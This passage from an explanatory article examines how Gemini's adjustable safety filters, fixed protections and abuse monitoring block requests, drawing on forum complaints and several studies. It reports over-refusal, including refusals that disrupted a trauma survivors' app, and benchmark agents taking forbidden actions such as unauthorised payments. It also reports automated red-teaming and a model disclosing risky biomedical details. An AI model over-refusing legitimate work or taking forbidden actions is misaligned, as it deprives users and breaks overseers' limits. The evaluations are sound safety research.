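Google also checks for misuse separately from the safety settings. For the Developer API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans for violations that include hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, the same four subjects as the main adjustable filters. Google keeps prompts, context and output for 55 days for this purpose, and authorised employees may review flagged material. The page mentions no exemption for applications with the filters off, so a developer could get into trouble with Google even if no requests are blocked.

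Google may begin by emailing a developer to ask about their use. It may also limit or suspend access, or close the account as a last resort for serious violations. If Google notifies a developer of a suspension or closure, it also provides a link to appeal. On the cloud platform, Google may log a customer's prompts to most of its models if its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and it keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separately negotiated contract, are exempt from this logging by default.

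## Checking whether the filters block too much or too little

Most public complaints about Gemini's filters are about blocking too much. Many of these complaints are poor evidence about the safety settings, because the user had already turned the adjustable filters off and something else probably stopped the request. A few researchers have counted blocks, usually while studying another question. There is even less evidence on how much harmful text the adjustable filters let through.

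### The app for survivors of sexual violence

In May 2025, an update to a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro disrupted an app that helps survivors of sexual violence turn their accounts into structured reports for the police, a lawyer or a therapist. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* attributes the app to Jack Darcy, a software developer and security researcher in Brisbane. Darcy said therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used his apps.

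The forum post *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, evidently about the same app, describes the app's own filtering layer, which users could turn off. After the update, even with every filter disabled, the model replied "I can't help with that" or produced what the post calls "hollow boilerplate".

The post describes text and mentions no block code, so the model most likely refused, which no safety setting controls. Techzine instead reports that safety settings had stopped working and that content was "automatically blocked". But it also says the model refused to give general mental health support, which a change in the model explains better than a filter for sexually explicit content does.

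The app may not have requested the new model. According to a reply to the forum post, Google had silently redirected the name "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" to the May version. In another reply, someone pointed out that preview models are for testing, not for finished products. That is a fair warning, but a date in a model's name suggests that the model won't change. Techzine reported that Google had confirmed it knew of the complaint but hadn't explained what had changed.

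### Erased responses in AI Studio

In March 2026, AI Studio users complained that Google had started erasing whole responses instead of stopping them partway. Many were writing fiction or role-playing. In the forum thread *Why expose safety controls in AI Studio if they don’t actually work?*, one user reported frequently seeing "Content blocked" even with the categories set to Off.

In the thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, the first reply from Google came from a staff member who hadn't seen the change and asked for a screen recording. The staff member added that "AI Studio is not a creative writing platform" but a place for developers to test models before building with the API, and that the safety behaviour seemed to be "working as intended".

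The second reply, in the thread about the controls, described the filters shown in AI Studio as "a very old set of safety filters". According to the reply, they were kept as a fallback for early models such as Gemini 1 and were "no longer applicable in most cases".

Both replies probably came from Logan Kilpatrick, who co-wrote Google's announcement of the September 2024 change in defaults. A later poster in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* attributes the "very old" reply to "Logan". Another poster addresses him by name and complains that he asked for examples a month earlier and never responded to them.

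Google doesn't appear to have announced any change to the filters since then. Kilpatrick returned to the thread to say that a problem with error messages "should be cleaned up now", but users immediately objected that their complaint was about blocking. One of them said the thread had about 200 messages by then.

Kilpatrick's "very old" reply seems to conflict with Google's documentation, which still describes working thresholds for current models and recommends the filters for user-facing applications. Kilpatrick may have meant only that most people no longer need the filters, since they are off by default. But the documentation reuses sample results, so it is not strong evidence that the filters work well.

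The reply suggests why turning the sliders to Off didn't help. If the visible filters weren't causing the blocks, a fixed protection or some other check probably was. One poster in the thread about the controls reached the same conclusion, and had also seen blocks during complex coding tasks. Another user suspected that the blocks affected Russian text more than other languages. Nobody outside Google could confirm either pattern without the block codes and comparable requests that went through.

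### How often Gemini blocked researchers' requests

In *CRADLE BENCH*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models recognise mental health crises. They had mental health professionals label 600 Reddit posts for problems such as suicidal thoughts, rape and child abuse, and asked each model to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing for 14 posts, or 2.3%. The logged code was PROHIBITED_CONTENT, so the blocks came from a protection that developers can't adjust.

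The scores that Byun and colleagues give for each label show what kinds of posts are missing. For past child abuse, for example, Gemini's recall of 0.846 fits 22 correct answers out of 26, although the full test set has 31 such labels. The same arithmetic for the other labels gives:

| Label | Labels on the blocked posts |
|---|---|
| Rape | 7 |
| Sexual harassment | 7 |
| Child abuse | 6 |
| No crisis | 1 |
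| Suicidal thoughts, self-harm or domestic violence | 0 |

(The total is more than 14 because a post can have several labels.) Google says this code usually means child sexual abuse material, so the filter may have misclassified survivors' accounts of abuse as the material itself. An app like Darcy's could run into the same blocks.

The blocks also affected Gemini's measured accuracy. It labelled 78.2% of the posts exactly right if blocked posts are excluded, and 76.3% if they count as errors.

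*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether videos shown to test accounts in France, Italy and Sweden were harmful. The model received about 5,300 videos in two forms. Google blocked 64 when the input was eight still frames plus text and 57 when it was the video itself, or about 1.1% of all inputs. These blocks had the code PROHIBITED_CONTENT.

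Saffari and Pierri could link 23 of the 64 blocks to a subject, because only those videos came from keyword searches. The block rate was highest for nudity searches, at about 4.8%, followed by sexually suggestive content at 2.6%. These percentages are rough because there were so few blocks, but they suggest that the audit undercounted the most explicit content, since blocked videos dropped out of the results. The effect on the overall figures was small. In France, for example, the reported share of harmful videos was 27.0%, and it would have been 28.4% if every blocked or unreadable result had been harmful.

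Researchers working with violent images may lose more of their material. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which tested how well models predict viewers' emotions, found that GPT-4.1 blocked only sexually explicit images, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked pictures of accident victims, severe injuries and even predators eating their prey.

A block rate alone doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) comes closer to showing this by giving AI agents pairs of office tasks with the same business goal. The company's records or policies forbid the action in the suspicious version and allow it in the harmless one. For example, a supervisor might ask the agent to approve a payment after a new policy has lowered the approval limit. In the harmless version, the lower limit has not yet taken effect.

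The filters blocked three of Gemini 4's 561 suspicious runs and one of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. They blocked none of the 564 harmless runs of either model. This is encouraging, but all three Gemini 4 blocks came from repeats of one task, so they amount to a single example. Gemini 4 failed to complete about 6% of the harmless tasks for other reasons, and a developer who saw only the unfinished work could mistake those failures for blocks.

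*AssurAI* (2025), a Korean project that collects prompts for testing AI risks, reported a far higher block rate. In its image test, about 40% of the 1,160 prompts given to Gemini 1.5 Flash were still blocked after up to three attempts.

| Study | Gemini model | What it received | Blocked | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byun and colleagues | 2.5 Pro | 600 crisis posts | 14 (2.3%) | PROHIBITED_CONTENT |
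| Saffari and Pierri | 2.5 Flash | About 5,300 videos, as frames and text | 64 (1.2%) | PROHIBITED_CONTENT |
| Zhao and Lin | Gemini 4 | 561 suspicious runs | 3 (0.5%) | Message only |
| Zhao and Lin | Gemini 4 | 564 harmless runs | 0 | None |
| *AssurAI* | 1.5 Flash | 1,160 risk prompts | About 40% | "Safety policies" |

Combining these figures into one block rate for Gemini would be a mistake, because the result would depend mostly on how many risky requests each team sent. Adding the crisis posts to the videos gives 1.3%, and adding the *AssurAI* prompts raises that to nearly 8%, although no filter has changed. The studies also tested different models, and at least two counted blocks by fixed protections, which don't show the effect of a developer's choice of threshold.

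Forum posts can't provide a rate because people rarely post about requests that worked, so there is no count of successful requests to compare with the blocks. The 200 messages in the AI Studio thread include many "daily reminders" to Kilpatrick, so they can't be counted as 200 cases. Posts like these are useful for finding problems to test.

### Abusive text and changes between model versions

The best-known comparison of ratings between model versions is ChrisMICDUP's complaint about blocking too little, *Safety Settings not being applied correctly*. ChrisMICDUP reported sending the same message, which contained obscenities and a death threat, to two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, with every category set to BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH. With version -001, the filter rated harassment and dangerous content high and blocked the response. With version -002, it rated dangerous content negligible and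 everything else low, so it blocked nothing.

The developer had set the thresholds explicitly, so the new default can't explain the difference. A reply on Google's cloud forum attributed it to the filters themselves, which are "not versioned independently of the model". A new model version can therefore come with new filters, and the same threshold may block different text.

Another possible explanation is that the two models wrote different responses. The block on -001 had the finish reason SAFETY, which applies to the response and not to the user's message. In the developer's live application, the prompt asked Gemini to rate a question for relevance and to return -5 if it was severely toxic. A filter would probably not block a response that was only a number, however abusive the question.

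ChrisMICDUP later switched to the strictest threshold and still saw abusive messages get through. Gemini once rated a phrase negligible in every category, although Perspective, a separate tool for scoring toxic comments, consistently rated it 98.8% likely to be toxic. A milder remark about banning "old white guys" from a public pool scored 50.2% on Perspective, but Gemini once blocked it with a high rating for harassment. The developer decided to keep using Perspective, which was sensible for an application that needs to screen what users write, since Gemini's ratings may describe only the model's replies.

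Filters are tied to model versions, so moving to a new model changes both the text that the model writes and the classifier that scores it. Both can also change without any action by the developer if Google redirects a model name, as it reportedly did in the Darcy case. Requesting a specific stable version reduces this risk until Google retires that version. After a change, the developer can rerun the old test prompts to see whether the total number of blocks is different, but also has to compare the responses to learn whether the filter or the model is responsible.

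### Fewer refusals in Gemini 2.5

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the Gemini 2.0 models as substantially safer than Gemini 1.5 but acknowledges that they "over-refused on a wide variety of benign user requests". Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse such requests less often. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 13.2% lower on Google's measure of helpfulness and instruction following, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.6% higher.

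This came with slightly more policy violations in some areas. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke Google's content policies 8.2% less often in English text, but 1.1% more often in other languages and 6.4% more often when responding to images. Gemini 2.0 Flash had done better than 2.5 Flash on both text measures. Google's staff reviewed the flagged responses and judged nearly all of them to be false alarms or not egregious. The real violations were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful content that users had explicitly requested, often for creative work such as historical fiction.

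Google also used other Gemini models as attackers that kept adjusting their prompts to make the tested model fail. The percentages below therefore describe persistent attacks, not ordinary use.

| Model | Helpfulness violations | Dangerous content violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash (-002) | 9.5% | 38.3% |
| 2.0 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| 2.5 Flash | 6.6% | 26.9% |
| 1.5 Pro (-002) | 8.9% | 43.5% |
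| 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 24.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer refusals and fewer dangerous content violations than 1.5 Pro, so reducing refusals doesn't have to increase dangerous content. For the Flash models, dangerous content violations rose slightly between 2.0 and 2.5 but stayed well below the 1.5 level.

These averages are consistent with Darcy's account. Google compared Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 1.5, whereas his app broke between two previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can also refuse fewer requests overall while refusing more on one sensitive subject. The people complaining about AI Studio in 2026 were doing the kind of creative work in which Google had found more violations. Google may have tightened its checks in response to those violations, but there is no direct evidence of this.

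### Harmful output and the missing filter test

Google's figures mostly describe the model rather than the filters. *Gemini* (2023), its first technical report on the model family, says Google ran its content safety tests without the safety filtering that users would normally have. The *Gemini 2.5* report doesn't give block rates for the adjustable filters either.

Outside researchers usually test the model and its safeguards together. In *BioDisclose*, for example, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) sent risky biomedical requests through the official APIs, with Google's safeguards left in place, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed detailed technical information in 36.7% of cases. They didn't compare different safety settings, so the result can't show whether a stricter threshold for dangerous content would have blocked any of those answers.

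The office tasks have a similar limitation. Zhao and Lin found that Gemini 3.8 Flash took a forbidden action in about a tenth of the suspicious runs, and that a filter stopped only one run. But the adjustable filters screen for harmful text, and a model can make an unauthorised payment without producing any, so loosening or tightening the filters would probably have made little difference.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the effect of the adjustable filters. Researchers could do this by applying the procedure described earlier for choosing a threshold to one model version and a shared set of prompts. Until then, developers can only use their own results to judge how much harmful text a given threshold lets through.
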